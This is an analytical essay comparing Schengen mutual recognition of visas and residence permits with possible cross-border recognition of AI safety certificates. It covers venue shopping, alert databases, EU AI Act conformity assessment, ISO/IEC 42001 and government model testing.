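# Schengen Visa Recognition as a Model for Recognising Foreign AI Safety Certificates, and the Weakest-Entry-Point Problem

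## What mutual recognition means for visas and for AI certificates

Under mutual recognition, each participating state accepts the others' decisions as if it had made them itself, within agreed limits. European countries apply it to travellers in the Schengen Area, a group of 29 states that have given up routine checks at the borders between them. A foreign engineer who holds a Portuguese residence permit can fly to Vienna for a week without Austria's prior approval, because Austria accepts Portugal's decision to grant the permit.

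Governments face a similar choice over artificial intelligence. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that developers in the United States and China build most of the strongest general-purpose models, while the risks affect every country. If one state has tested such a model and certified it as safe enough, other states can accept that finding or test the model again. Schengen's members have been working out for four decades when to rely on another country's paperwork, so their arrangement is worth comparing with the AI case. The comparison is an analogy with no established proposal behind it, and it may fail because a model differs from a traveller.

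### Repeat, harmonise or recognise

Salma, a Moroccan engineer, lives in Lisbon on a Portuguese residence permit and wants to spend a week in Vienna. In an invented AI example, a body in Singapore has tested a language model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and has passed it, and the developer now wants to offer the model in Canada. Portugal and Singapore are the issuing states here, and Austria and Canada are the recognising states, which have to decide what effect to give the foreign document.

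Austria and Canada could repeat the assessment. Salma would apply for an Austrian visa, and a consular officer would check her passport, funds and record again. Canadian testers would run their own cyberattack tests and apply their own pass mark. Trade lawyers call the underlying rule national treatment. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, describe it as a light constraint, because the importing state may not discriminate against foreign products but may otherwise set whatever standards it thinks right. The importing state keeps full control, but the applicant must be examined again in every country.

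Harmonisation means that several states adopt the same substantive rules or tests. Portugal and Austria could agree on one list of entry conditions, and Singapore and Canada on one cyberattack test with one pass mark. They would then agree on what counts as good enough, but somebody would still have to apply the rules to Salma and to the model. Harmonisation alone does not prevent a second examination, because each state could still insist on doing its own. Austria could share every rule with Portugal and still require an Austrian officer to read Salma's bank statements.

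Under recognition, Austria admits Salma because she holds the Portuguese permit, and Canada allows the model onto its market because it has the Singaporean certificate. Nicolaidis and Shaffer define this as a transfer of regulatory authority, subject to agreed conditions, from the country where a transaction takes place to the country the product or person comes from. In their best-known example, the *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979, the European Court of Justice held that Germany had to admit a French liqueur made to French standards, because a label would protect German consumers well enough. The European Commission now states as a general principle that, where EU legislation has not fully harmonised the rules, a good lawfully sold in one member country can be sold in another even if it breaks some of the local technical rules. There may be exceptions for public safety, health and the environment.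 An AI safety certificate would fall squarely within the areas those exceptions cover, so trade in ordinary goods is a weak precedent for it.

Real arrangements mix these approaches, and others are available. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The Contribution of Mutual Recognition to International Regulatory Co-operation*, treat mutual recognition as one of eleven mechanisms of co-operation between regulators. Mixing is possible because a standard is distinct from the procedure for checking that a product meets it, which specialists call conformity assessment. Nicolaidis and Shaffer think most analysts underrate this distinction. States can combine harmonisation and recognition of standards in any proportion, but they have less choice about checking. Unless somebody sets up a world enforcement agency, a state either checks for itself or recognises a check done elsewhere.

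In a mixed arrangement, Singapore's testers could examine the model against *Canada's* standard, and Canada could accept the result. Canada would keep its own rules and save its own testers the work. The European Union and the United States tried an arrangement of this kind in 1997. Nicolaidis and Shaffer explain that such arrangements tend to disappoint because assessors have to learn the rules of every destination and firms still pay for a separate test under each set of rules. By 2004 the European Commission had concluded that such agreements were unattainable, and it preferred ones based on equivalent or common standards.

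### Schengen and its documents

Schengen began in 1985 as an agreement between France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. *The Schengen area explained*, by the Council of the EU, says it now covers more than 450 million people in 25 of the 27 EU states and in Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Of the other two EU states, Cyprus is in the process of joining and Ireland has an opt-out. Schengen members do not check people at their shared borders except in response to specific threats, and they control the outer border by common criteria. The law on borders, visas, police cooperation and shared databases that underpins this system is called the Schengen acquis.

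A Schengen short-stay visa lets a visitor from outside the EU stay for up to 90 days in any 180-day period, normally anywhere in the Schengen area. According to the European Commission, individual states issue the visa under harmonised standards, and officers at the outer border then check the holder on behalf of all Schengen states. A Spanish consulate in Rabat, for example, applies the common rules, and the other member states accept its decision on each applicant.

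The long-stay visa, marked with the letter D, is a national document for stays of more than three months. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 265/2010* (2010), a state issues it according to its own law or EU law, for at most one year. If the state lets the person stay longer, it must replace the visa with a residence permit. EMN Belgium's *Have a look at the term "residence permit"*, using the European Migration Network's glossary, defines a residence permit as any authorisation by an EU state's authorities that allows a non-EU national to stay legally on its territory.

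Holders of a national residence permit or long-stay (D) visa can make short visits to other Schengen states. The European Parliament's *Movement of persons with a long-stay visa* explains that before 2010, D visa holders could cross other Schengen states only on the way to the state that had issued the visa. They could not visit those states during their stay or cross them on the way home. States were supposed to issue residence permits soon after arrival, which would have solved the problem, but they increasingly issued them late or not at all. The 2010 regulation gave D visa holders the same travel rights as permit holders without changing the conditions for issuing the visa.

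Schengen states recognise each other's decisions on both short-stay and long-stay visas. They have harmonised the rules for short stays, but national law still supplies many of the rules for long stays. AI testing currently looks more like the long-stay case. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, describes standards whose vocabularies only partly overlap, which makes test results hard to compare across borders.

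### Evaluations, certificates and accreditation

An AI evaluation tests what a model or system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In the Singaporean example, testers might give the model forty practice computer networks and count how many it breaks into. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, says sound practice requires, among other things, an estimate of the uncertainty in the result and a realistic set of the software tools that users would put around the model. An evaluation produces evidence, such as a count of three networks out of forty, but does not determine whether anyone may sell the model.

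An AI safety certificate is a formal statement by an authorised body that an identified AI system, model or developer meets a stated requirement. If the requirement is a limit, for example five networks out of forty, the certificate records the body's decision that the model stays under it.

AI certificates vary a good deal in what they cover. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, is easy to misunderstand. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) stresses that it is a standard for management systems and sets no technical specification for an individual AI system. Certification under it is closer to a finding that a travel agency keeps its files in order than to a visa for one of its customers.

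Accreditation is a formal finding that a testing or certifying body is competent. EU product law has a related concept, the notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products against EU law. The 1997 agreement between the EU and the United States relied on similar checks. Each side accepted test results from the other's assessment bodies, and evaluators used international guides to judge those bodies. The closest equivalent in Schengen is the evaluation a country must pass before its consulates can issue visas valid in the other Schengen countries.

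A state can extend trust at any of these levels. It can accept a foreign test result and still decide for itself about the model, or it can accept the foreign certificate and with it the foreign decision. It can also accept another country's accreditation of certifiers, which means accepting decisions by bodies it may never have dealt with. Only accepting the certificate resembles what Austria does with Salma's permit. At present, foreign evaluation bodies often make no decision that another state could accept. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, and found that governments in those jurisdictions had set up almost every evaluation body without the power to act on its findings.

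### What states gain and what they give up

The most obvious reason for recognition is that it avoids repeated work. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the policy institute CEPA, warns that competing national standards could leave AI companies with a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, add that consistent rules ease trade and lower barriers for firms entering a market. A small developer may not be able to afford ten rounds of testing, though a large one probably can.

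Recognition also brings faster access. When Schengen states did not recognise each other's D visas for travel, people with the right to live in one state could not visit another until an office had issued them a second document. Similarly, an AI model that has to wait six months for another country's testers may be out of date by the time they finish.

Scarce expertise is perhaps the strongest reason to recognise foreign AI certificates. When Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model as too dangerous to release, the British institute was, according to CEPA, the only body outside the United States with access to judge its safety. Most other governments could not have repeated that assessment, whatever their laws required. But states can pool expertise without accepting one another's verdicts, so a shortage of testers is a better argument for sharing evidence than for recognising certificates.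 *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea taking part, which tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages.

In return for these gains, the recognising state gives up its own decision at the point of entry. Austria cannot weigh Salma's case before she arrives. Canada would have to admit a model that its own testers might have failed. People resist this even where the stakes are lower. Nicolaidis and Shaffer recall the proposed "Bolkestein directive", which would have let firms sell services across the EU under the rules of their home country. Opponents across the political spectrum saw it as a threat to the social and economic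 order of the receiving states. The EU's enlargement by ten countries added to this fear because it widened the economic gaps between members.

With AI, the loss of control would affect some states more than others. Schwab and colleagues describe countries that must govern models built elsewhere, by companies they can neither license nor tax. Such a country has few powers over these models besides controlling what enters its market, and recognition would give part of that control to another state. Yet many of these countries would struggle to test a leading model properly, so they would often be giving up a decision they were badly placed to make. Whether recognition benefits them overall depends on how well the issuing states decide.

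### The weakest entry point

Suppose that ten states accept one another's AI safety certificates and that nine of them test strictly. A developer whose model would fail in those nine can apply to the tenth, pass, and then sell the model in all ten. The nine states' strict tests then protect nobody from that model, including their own citizens. A traveller who picks the consulate with the most lenient reputation does the same thing on a smaller scale. Faveri and colleagues call the practice "regulatory venue shopping" when firms do it, and they list preventing it as one purpose of consistent rules. The weakest-entry-point problem is that protection across a recognition area therefore tends to fall to the level of its most lenient accessible issuer. Access matters as much as leniency, because a careless issuer lets less through if it accepts only local applicants or if few outsiders know it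 is careless.

### The parts of the comparison

Schengen's members have several defences against this problem, and each may or may not carry over to AI, so the analogy needs testing part by part, starting with the right a document confers. Salma's permit lets her visit Vienna but not work there. The German migration office, BAMF, describes the general entitlement as a stay of up to 90 days without gainful employment. A recognised AI certificate would need equally definite limits. For instance, it might allow a company to sell a model to the public but not to install it in a power station.

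An AI certificate is harder than a visa to match to the thing it certifies. Salma is the same person in June as she was in January, and an officer can compare her face with a photograph. The ITU describes AI models as now updating weekly, so a certificate issued in January may describe a model that nobody is using by June. The standard for issuing certificates is a separate question. States could agree on a common test and pass mark, as they did with the rules for short-stay visas, or leave more to each issuer, as they do with long-stay visas.

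Schengen states share alerts, including alerts to refuse a person entry, through a common database called the Schengen Information System (SIS). A state must search the SIS before it grants a long-stay visa or a residence permit, and if it finds a refusal alert, it must consult the state that entered it. An AI counterpart would be a common record of models that had failed a test or caused harm, which every certifier would have to search before approving a model. Schengen also has checks on the states that issue visas. A country that wants to join goes through a series of evaluations, and all existing members must then agree to admit it.

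Finally, staged membership allows a country to take on some of these duties before it gains all the rights. Ireland keeps its own border and visa policy but takes part in the SIS. Cyprus has been preparing for years, and on 1 December 2026 the European Commission declared it ready for full membership. The Brussels Times' *European Commission declares Cyprus ready to join the Schengen Area* (2026) gives 1 July 2027 as a possible date of entry, if the member states agree in the Council. An AI regime could likewise connect a new state to the shared alerts some years before anyone accepted its certificates.

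## How one Schengen state's visa or permit works in the others

Salma can spend her week in Vienna because of two articles in a 1990 treaty, the *Convention Implementing the Schengen Agreement*. Under Article 18, each state decides for itself whom to admit for more than three months. Under Article 21, someone admitted this way by one state may visit the others for up to 90 days in any 180, subject to a few conditions. Neither article requires Portugal to apply Austria's criteria. Most of the articles' current wording comes from EU Regulation 265/2010.

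### From application to travel

Before she had a residence permit, Salma needed a long-stay visa to move to Portugal. Suppose she applied for it at the Portuguese consulate in Rabat, under Portugal's own rules for foreign workers. Portuguese officials decided whether her job offer, savings and record justified the move, and they had to search the SIS for alerts against her. No Austrian official reviewed the file, and Austria could not have blocked the visa just because its own rules for engineers were stricter.

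Portugal then had to put its decision into a standard form. Long-stay visas use the same format as short-stay visas, and consulates follow common instructions for filling them in. States were already using this format, which has strong protection against forgery, when the European Commission put forward the reform in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009). An Austrian officer can therefore check that the visa is genuine without knowing why Portugal granted it.

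The visa lasts for a year at most and gives its holder the same right to travel as the residence permit that replaces it. Salma could therefore have visited Vienna in her first month in Lisbon.

The limit on a permit holder's visits to other Schengen states has changed twice. As written in 1990, Article 21 allowed up to three months but set no period over which to count them. The 2010 reform set the limit at three months in any six. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 610/2013* (2013) changed it to 90 days in any 180-day period from 18 October 2013.

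Under the current rule, Salma can spend a combined total of 90 days in Schengen states other than Portugal in any 180-day period. To check this, an official takes each day of a visit, looks back over 180 days and counts the days she has spent in those states. If she spends 60 days in Austria from 1 January and 30 days in France in May, she has used her whole allowance. She can visit those states again from 30 June, when her January days begin to drop out of the count.

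For ordinary visitors, the older method counted days forward from the first entry, while the newer one counts backward. The Swiss Federal Department of Justice and Police illustrated the change with a tourist who spends 30 days in the area in April and wants another 30 in October, which both methods allow. The results differ when visits are close together. Under the forward count, a tourist could enter for a day, return for the last 89 days of the period, leave briefly and come back for 90 more. The backward count rules out this stay of almost six months with hardly a break.

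To live in Vienna or take a job there, Salma normally needs Austrian permission, however long her Portuguese permit has left to run.

### What the visited state can still require

Salma must also meet three of the entry conditions for short stays, the current version of which is in the Schengen Borders Code, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/399* (2016). She needs a passport that is less than ten years old and valid for at least three months after she plans to leave. She must be able to explain the purpose of her visit and show that she can pay for her stay and her journey back. Each state sets its own reference amounts for these costs. Finally, she must not be a threat to any member state's internal security, public policy, public health or foreign relations.

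Article 21 also requires that Salma not be on the visited state's national list of alerts. This list matters because Article 21 does not require her to be free of refusal alerts in the SIS, as short-stay visa holders must be. The omission fits the rule for disagreements between states. If Austria has entered an alert against Salma and Portugal, after consulting Austria, still decides to give her a permit, Austria must withdraw the alert from the SIS but may put her on its own list. Austria can then keep her out of its own territory, but it cannot cancel her Portuguese permit or automatically close the other 27 states to her. A French officer could still treat an Austrian alert as evidence that she is a threat to a member state.

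Even a traveller who fails one of the conditions can usually get home. If Salma lands in Vienna from Rabat without enough money for a holiday in Austria, Austria must still let her pass through on her way to Portugal, unless she is on its national list with an instruction to refuse entry or transit.

Officers check these conditions mainly at the outer border. Since a 2021 amendment, the rules have included a search of the Visa Information System, a shared database of visas, to confirm the holder's identity and the validity of her long-stay visa or permit. But a flight from Lisbon to Vienna stays inside the area, so normally no border officer asks Salma about her money or her plans. The conditions still apply to her, but Austria usually has no chance to check them before she arrives.

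The 90-day limit is even harder to enforce. The Entry/Exit System records short-stay visitors as they cross the outer border, but not people with residence permits or long-stay visas. Journeys within the area leave no border record. The 1990 convention required foreign visitors to report to the authorities of each state they entered, on arrival or within three working days, though states could grant exemptions. Since 2013 each state has been able to choose whether to impose this duty. Without it, Austrian police who suspected Salma of overstaying would have to reconstruct her movements from evidence such as tickets and hotel bills.

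If they showed that Salma had overstayed, she would have to go to Portugal at once, because she holds its permit. Portugal therefore bears most of the consequences of its own decision, since Salma spends most of her time there and returns there when another state requires her to leave. This probably helps to explain why Austria can tolerate Portuguese criteria that it didn't help write.

### Why the 2010 reform came about

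The convention included no right to travel on long-stay visas. The European Commission explained in its proposal that none had seemed necessary, because residence permits generally followed soon after arrival at the time. This became a problem once states fell behind with the permits. Carlos Coelho, who drafted the report by the European Parliament (2010) on the proposal, gave the example of a student on a course in Belgium who could not visit a specialised library in the Netherlands or spend a weekend in Barcelona, although a tourist with a short-stay visa could do both. He mentioned thousands of complaints.

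The Council of the European Union had already tried a narrower remedy in *Council Regulation (EC) No 1091/2001* (2001), which let a long-stay visa also serve as a short-stay visa for its first three months, but only if the issuing state had applied the common short-stay criteria to the applicant. Officials called this a D+C visa. The Council described the measure as a first step towards harmonising the conditions for long-stay visas, so at that point it still tied recognition to common criteria.

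Most states issued few D+C visas or none. The Commission found that many consular staff had never heard of them and that some national computer systems could not process the application or print the sticker. Some states had their consulates issue residence permits directly, which made the visa unnecessary. Holders whose permit had still not arrived after three months could be stranded. They had to apply for a separate short-stay visa, which some states refused to give to people already living in the area. Some states also reasoned that the D+C visa had used up the holder's three months.

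This failure is only weak evidence against common criteria, since most of the reasons were administrative and the Commission reported no dispute over the criteria. It is better evidence that states may not adopt an optional document. Offering a second kind of visa would have required these states to train staff and change software, and they had little reason to do so when the people who benefited mostly wanted to travel elsewhere.

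The Commission first proposed abolishing the D+C visa and making states issue permits faster. It then concluded that most states were unwilling or unable to issue them faster, and proposed letting people travel on the ordinary D visa. The European Parliament approved the reform in March 2010 by 562 votes to 29, with 51 abstentions. Its legal affairs committee had wanted more pressure on the states that were breaking their duty to issue permits, and asked the Commission to take them to court where possible. Cecilia Wikström, who wrote one of the committee's opinions, also warned that an urgent solution to a complex problem might have unintended consequences. The final regulation therefore required the Commission to report by April 2012 on how the regulation was working.

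### Does an alert search remove the added risk?

The case for recognising long-stay visas is in recitals 3, 4 and 6 of the 2010 regulation, part of the numbered opening section where EU laws give the reasons for their rules. According to recital 3, states already treated residence permits as equivalent to short-stay visas for travel, and long-stay visas should have the same effect. Recital 4 says that visa holders may therefore travel under the same conditions as permit holders, and that the rules for issuing long-stay visas do not change. One worry is that people will enter through a state with loose rules. Recital 6 responds that every state will search the SIS before it issues a long-stay visa, so that the holder's freedom of movement "should not constitute any additional security risk".

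Whether that is true depends on what the risk is compared with. The Commission made a more careful claim in its proposal, that there was no additional risk compared to the holders of residence permits and short-stay visas. The European Parliament kept the comparison in its summary of the final act, but recital 6 leaves it out.

The claim is reasonable if long-stay visa holders are compared with permit holders. The same national authorities decide on both documents, and many of the visa holders would already have had permits if those authorities had worked faster. The reform also tightened the rules. The article in the 1990 text required a state to consult whichever state had entered an alert, but did not expressly require it to look for one. Coelho's report for the European Parliament said that several states had issued long-stay visas, and later permits, without searching the SIS. Border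 officers then met travellers who had valid visas but were also on the list of people to be refused entry. Since 2010, states have had to search the SIS systematically before issuing either document.

The comparison with short-stay visa holders is much less convincing. An alert search can find only people whom some state has already listed. Suppose 100 people whom Austria would have refused apply to a more lenient state, and 20 of them have alerts. A perfect search identifies those 20, though the lenient state may still admit some of them on humanitarian grounds. It decides the other 80 cases through its own examination. If the same people had applied for short-stay visas, they would have faced common refusal grounds as well as the search. In some cases, another state could also have objected before the visa was issued, under a consultation procedure that Eleonora Frasca describes in a commentary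 on two Dutch cases.

A search also shows only what states have recorded by that day. VFS Global, a company that handles visa applications for governments, explains that Polish authorities do not automatically withdraw a national visa when another state later enters an alert against the holder.

In another opinion for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, the MEP Piotr Borys warned of "visa shopping", in which a person refused by one state applies to another. He wanted equivalent checks and proper communication between states to prevent it. But when a first-time applicant picks the most lenient state, there is no earlier refusal or alert to find.

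A better defence of recital 6 does not depend on the search. Before 2010 the student in Belgium had no right to visit Amsterdam, but no border officer would normally have stopped her on the train. Somebody planning a crime there could have made the same journey. The reform mainly changed what law-abiding people could do, so it probably added little danger even if the search missed a good deal. This defence does not apply as well to AI certificates. A large developer that sells a model openly can hardly enter the Canadian market unnoticed, so a legal barrier would usually keep its product out. Recognition would remove that barrier, and Canada would depend more heavily on the quality of the foreign test.

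### National and common criteria

Schengen states share many more rules on short-stay visas than on long-stay visas like Salma's. The Visa Code, an EU regulation of 2009, sets the procedures and conditions for stays of up to 90 days. Before the states had a common visa, Article 10 of the 1990 convention provided that they would recognise one another's short-stay visas only if the issuing state had followed common conditions and criteria. But they recognised residence permits for travel from the start, whatever national rules the permits were issued under.

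Under the Visa Code articles set out in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2020), a state must refuse an applicant on certain common grounds, for instance if the applicant is a threat to the internal security of any member state. The articles also let a state with special reasons to admit someone who does not meet the usual conditions issue a visa with limited territorial validity. This visa is valid only in the issuing state, unless other states agree to accept it, so an exception to the common criteria for a short stay generally affects only the state that makes it.

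Little of this applies to long stays, as court cases have confirmed. In 2016 a Syrian couple from Aleppo applied at the Belgian embassy in Beirut for visas for themselves and their three children, so that they could claim asylum in Belgium. They relied on the Visa Code's provision for visas with limited territorial validity. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Code did not cover their applications because the family meant to stay for more than 90 days, according to its summary of the ruling, *Member States are not required, under EU law, to grant a humanitarian* (2017). The EU had adopted no measure on long-term humanitarian visas, so Belgian law alone governed the case.

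A Polish case tested whether the right to travel changes this. A consul had refused a long-stay visa to M.A., a foreign applicant who wanted to take a second-cycle degree in Poland, and Polish law did not let him challenge the refusal in court. The Polish Supreme Administrative Court asked whether EU law required such a challenge, given that a long-stay visa lets its holder travel freely under Article 21. Kosińska (2021), in *The role of the CJEU in the strengthening of the participation*, explains that the EU judges rejected this basis for a challenge because Article 21 gives a right to travel only to people who already have the visa. The judges also noted that EU law contained no general rules on issuing long-stay visas.

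M.A. might still succeed, because a 2016 EU directive on students and researchers includes a right to a legal challenge. The judges left the Polish court to decide whether the directive covered his application. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Darvate and Others* (2025) shows that the directive also covers admission. Applicants must show, among other things, that a university has accepted them, that they have or have applied for health insurance, and that they can support themselves. If they meet all the conditions, they are entitled to an authorisation, and the authorities must decide within 90 days of a complete application. The criteria for long stays are therefore largely national, with common rules for some groups.

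Schengen states therefore recognise each other's decisions even where they have not harmonised them, but limit the rights those decisions give. Portugal's decision lets Salma live and work in Portugal, but in other Schengen states, such as Austria, it only lets her visit.

Tourists who have passed the common short-stay test also get at most 90 days, so the limit is not a response to national visas being less reliable. Salma's Portuguese visa allows her as much time in Austria as an Austrian consulate could have given her under the common rules, although Portugal assessed her under its own. The states did not extend the right to live or work in their territory, but for short visits they accepted a national decision as a full substitute for a common one.

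### A limited certificate for an AI model

Under a similar rule for AI, a foreign certificate would allow limited deployment for a limited time, subject to a local refusal list. In the invented example, Singapore would test the language model by its own methods and issue a certificate in an agreed format, valid for no more than a year. Canada would let the developer offer the model to the public for, say, 90 days, but not for use in hospitals. A longer or riskier deployment would need Canadian approval, just as Salma needs Austrian permission to take a job in Vienna.

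Canada could set its own conditions without repeating Singapore's tests. The developer might have to state what the model is for, name a person in Canada who is responsible for it, and show that it can pay for any damage the model causes. These conditions would serve the same purpose as Salma's travel plans and bank balance. If Canadian officials had evidence that the model was dangerous, they could put it on a national refusal list, which would keep it off the Canadian market but let other countries decide for themselves.

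Such a rule would let states start before they agreed on a common test, which may take years. It would also give Canada time to examine the model while people were already using it. But it would have the same weakness as recital 6, because a refusal list protects Canada only from models that somebody has already found reason to distrust. If Singapore's test missed a dangerous ability and nobody else had looked for it, the model would not be on the list.

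A time limit also reduces risk less for AI than for travel. A visitor who stays for a week usually has less opportunity to cause trouble than one who stays for a year, but a model that can help with cyberattacks may do its worst damage on the first day, and millions of people may use it at once. Canada would need to limit the number of users and the tasks they could give the model, as well as the number of days. A 90-day limit would achieve very little for models whose developers publish the weights (the files needed to run a copy), because nobody can recall files that thousands of people have downloaded.

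For models that stay on the developer's own servers, Canada could enforce its limits better than Austria enforces the 90 days. The developer knows when it opened access to Canadian customers and roughly how many it has, and it can end that access on a fixed date. Canada could require the developer to keep these records and hand them over, whereas Austria has no comparable record of the days Salma has spent in Vienna.

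## AI safety certificates in 2026 and who accepts them abroad

Portugal issued Salma a permit that Austria can recognise, but it is less clear what a foreign government could recognise for AI. Public and private bodies issue certificates, test reports and registrations, but most of these cover something narrower than whether a model is safe. None of the main schemes appears to oblige a state outside the EU's single market to accept another country's finding.

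| Scheme | Who decides | What the result attests | Needed for market access? | Must other states accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU certificate for a high-risk AI system | A notified body | The system meets the AI Act's requirements | For some biometric systems and some products, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Within the EU, yes; elsewhere only under an agreement |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The developer, under the European Commission's supervision | Nothing, as there is no certificate | The developer has legal duties but needs no certificate | There is nothing to accept |
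| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A private certifier | The organisation manages its AI work by a set system | Generally no | No |
| American and British government tests | Government testers | How a model did in particular tests | No | No |
| Chinese registration of generative AI services | Chinese regulators | The service has met Chinese requirements | For many services open to the public, yes | No |

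### Who checks high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a system of AI safety certificates with legal force. Its most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for eight sensitive areas, among them hiring, education and border control, or AI in products the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, where a fault could injure someone. Before selling one, a company must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

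Most companies in the first group will check their own systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a page of its online guide to the Act, companies in seven of the eight areas follow a procedure called internal control, without a notified body. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for instance, examines its own documents and declares that it complies. This is like Salma assessing her own visa application, with Portugal keeping the right to inspect the file later. A foreign state that accepted the declaration would be relying mainly on the firm's own assessment.

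The eighth area is biometrics, which covers systems that identify people at a distance, categorise them by physical features or infer their emotions. A company may use internal control only if it has fully applied technical standards or specifications approved by the EU. Otherwise, a notified body must examine its technical documents and quality management system. If the standards are still missing when the rules take effect, more biometric firms will need an outside assessor.

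The company may choose any notified body, so a French firm that dislikes the French ones can use one in another country. If the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or the EU's own institutions, the company cannot choose, and a public supervisory authority does the notified body's job.

For regulated products, the AI check is part of the ordinary product check. If the law on medical devices requires a notified body to assess a program that reads X-rays, the same assessment must cover the AI Act's requirements. But an AI component does not by itself make an outside assessment necessary. Some product laws let manufacturers rely on approved standards instead of an outside assessor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that they may still do so if they also apply approved standards or specifications that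 cover all the AI requirements.

The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for telecoms and energy networks, explains in *Notification* that a national authority first verifies and designates an assessment body, then officially informs the Commission and the other member states. Only bodies that have completed this process may carry out outside assessments under the Act. The system resembles the Schengen short-stay visa, because national issuers apply common rules and the result counts in every member state.

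Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, three of Schengen's four non-EU members, may also join this system. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how states are carrying out the Act, reported in June 2026 that officials were examining whether to add the Act to the agreement that brings these three countries into the single market. Switzerland, the fourth, is outside that agreement and would need a separate arrangement.

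### Why there are few EU certificates to recognise

The European Union's requirements for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It said that delays in writing the standards and setting up national authorities would have made the rules much more expensive to follow.

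The assessors are behind schedule as well. Shortly before the Omnibus became final, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, complained in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that legislators had left almost two years largely unused. It expected that designation under the AI Act might not begin until early 2027, which would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and have them assess the devices.

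The Omnibus lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI in them as well, if an earlier check has covered their independence and competence under the AI Act's criteria. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. A body designated under several product laws needs to apply only once.

Even after the new dates, many systems will have no certificate. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without certification until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A foreign buyer who sees an AI product on sale in Germany in 2029 cannot infer that anyone in Europe has checked it under the Act, because the company may have assessed it alone or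 launched it just before the deadline.

### General-purpose models have no certificate

The language model in the Singaporean example would fall under a separate part of the AI Act. The Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of tasks, from a system built on it for a particular use. Developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Only the Commission supervises these duties, and notified bodies have no role in them.

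A developer can follow a code of practice to help show that it complies with the law. But the European Union notes that such codes have limited legal effect and give no "presumption of conformity", the legal benefit a company gets from applying an approved standard. The Commission publishes its view on whether a code is adequate. It does not certify the models of developers that sign the code. If Canada wanted to rely on European work on a leading model, it would have no certificate to accept, so it would have to ask for the underlying evidence.

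Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises an AI system when the same company or group makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on. If the system also needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it but gives the work to a notified body acting on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can take the work back at once if the body does it badly. This differs from Schengen practice, because the EU itself issues no visas. The rule excludes regulated products in most cases, so it will apply mainly to biometric systems. A notified body might assess a developer's emotion-recognition tool this way without testing whether the underlying model can help with cyberattacks.

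### Management-system certificates already cross borders

Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how organisations manage AI, have the most developed international recognition network. A private certifier audits a company's policies, records and division of responsibilities, and issues a certificate if they meet the standard. A national accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for certifiers that audit AI management. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another and accept each other's findings through international arrangements. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) has covered certifiers of management systems, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) has covered testing laboratories.

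Arrangements between accreditation bodies allow a Canadian bank to place some trust in a certificate from a Singaporean certifier it has never heard of. They work a little like Schengen's evaluations of new members, since each participant relies on a check of the issuer. But they do not oblige Canada to let a model onto its market.

The certificate would not help Canada much with that decision either, because a company could write careful procedures for assessing cyberattack risk, follow them, accept a high risk and still pass the audit.

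### Government tests

British and American testers look at the models themselves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the World Internet Conference, notes that the UK AI Security Institute drew on evaluations of more than 30 leading systems for its first trends report, in December 2025. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, has begun work on standards for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little human help. Both bodies have generally tested unreleased models by voluntary agreement with the developers.

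These tests give a foreign government better evidence about a dangerous ability than an ISO certificate could. But that government would still have to make its own decision about the model, and it would need details of the test to do so. Developers and testers may want to keep those details secret because an attacker could use them.

The American non-profit Fathom has promoted a different approach that would turn such findings into certificates. A government would set the safety outcomes it wanted and license private "independent verification organisations", which would devise the tests and verify developers that applied. Canada could then recognise a definite decision, but it would have to trust the foreign licensing authority as well as the tester, much as Austria trusts Portugal to supervise Portuguese consulates.

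### Korea, Singapore and China

Asian governments check AI in quite different ways. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, encourages companies to have high-impact systems verified or certified but does not generally require this before the systems are sold. Singapore has set up an evaluation sandbox for generative AI, where companies and testers can try out methods together, but participants do not receive anything like the certificate in the invented example.

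In China, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the service to the public. The requirements cover political content as well as more familiar risks, so a foreign government would have little reason to accept the registration as a whole. It might still want to recognise part of the assessment, such as the part on leaks of personal data, but it would need to see those results separately because the registration combines them with the rest.

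### How a foreign assessor could work for the EU market

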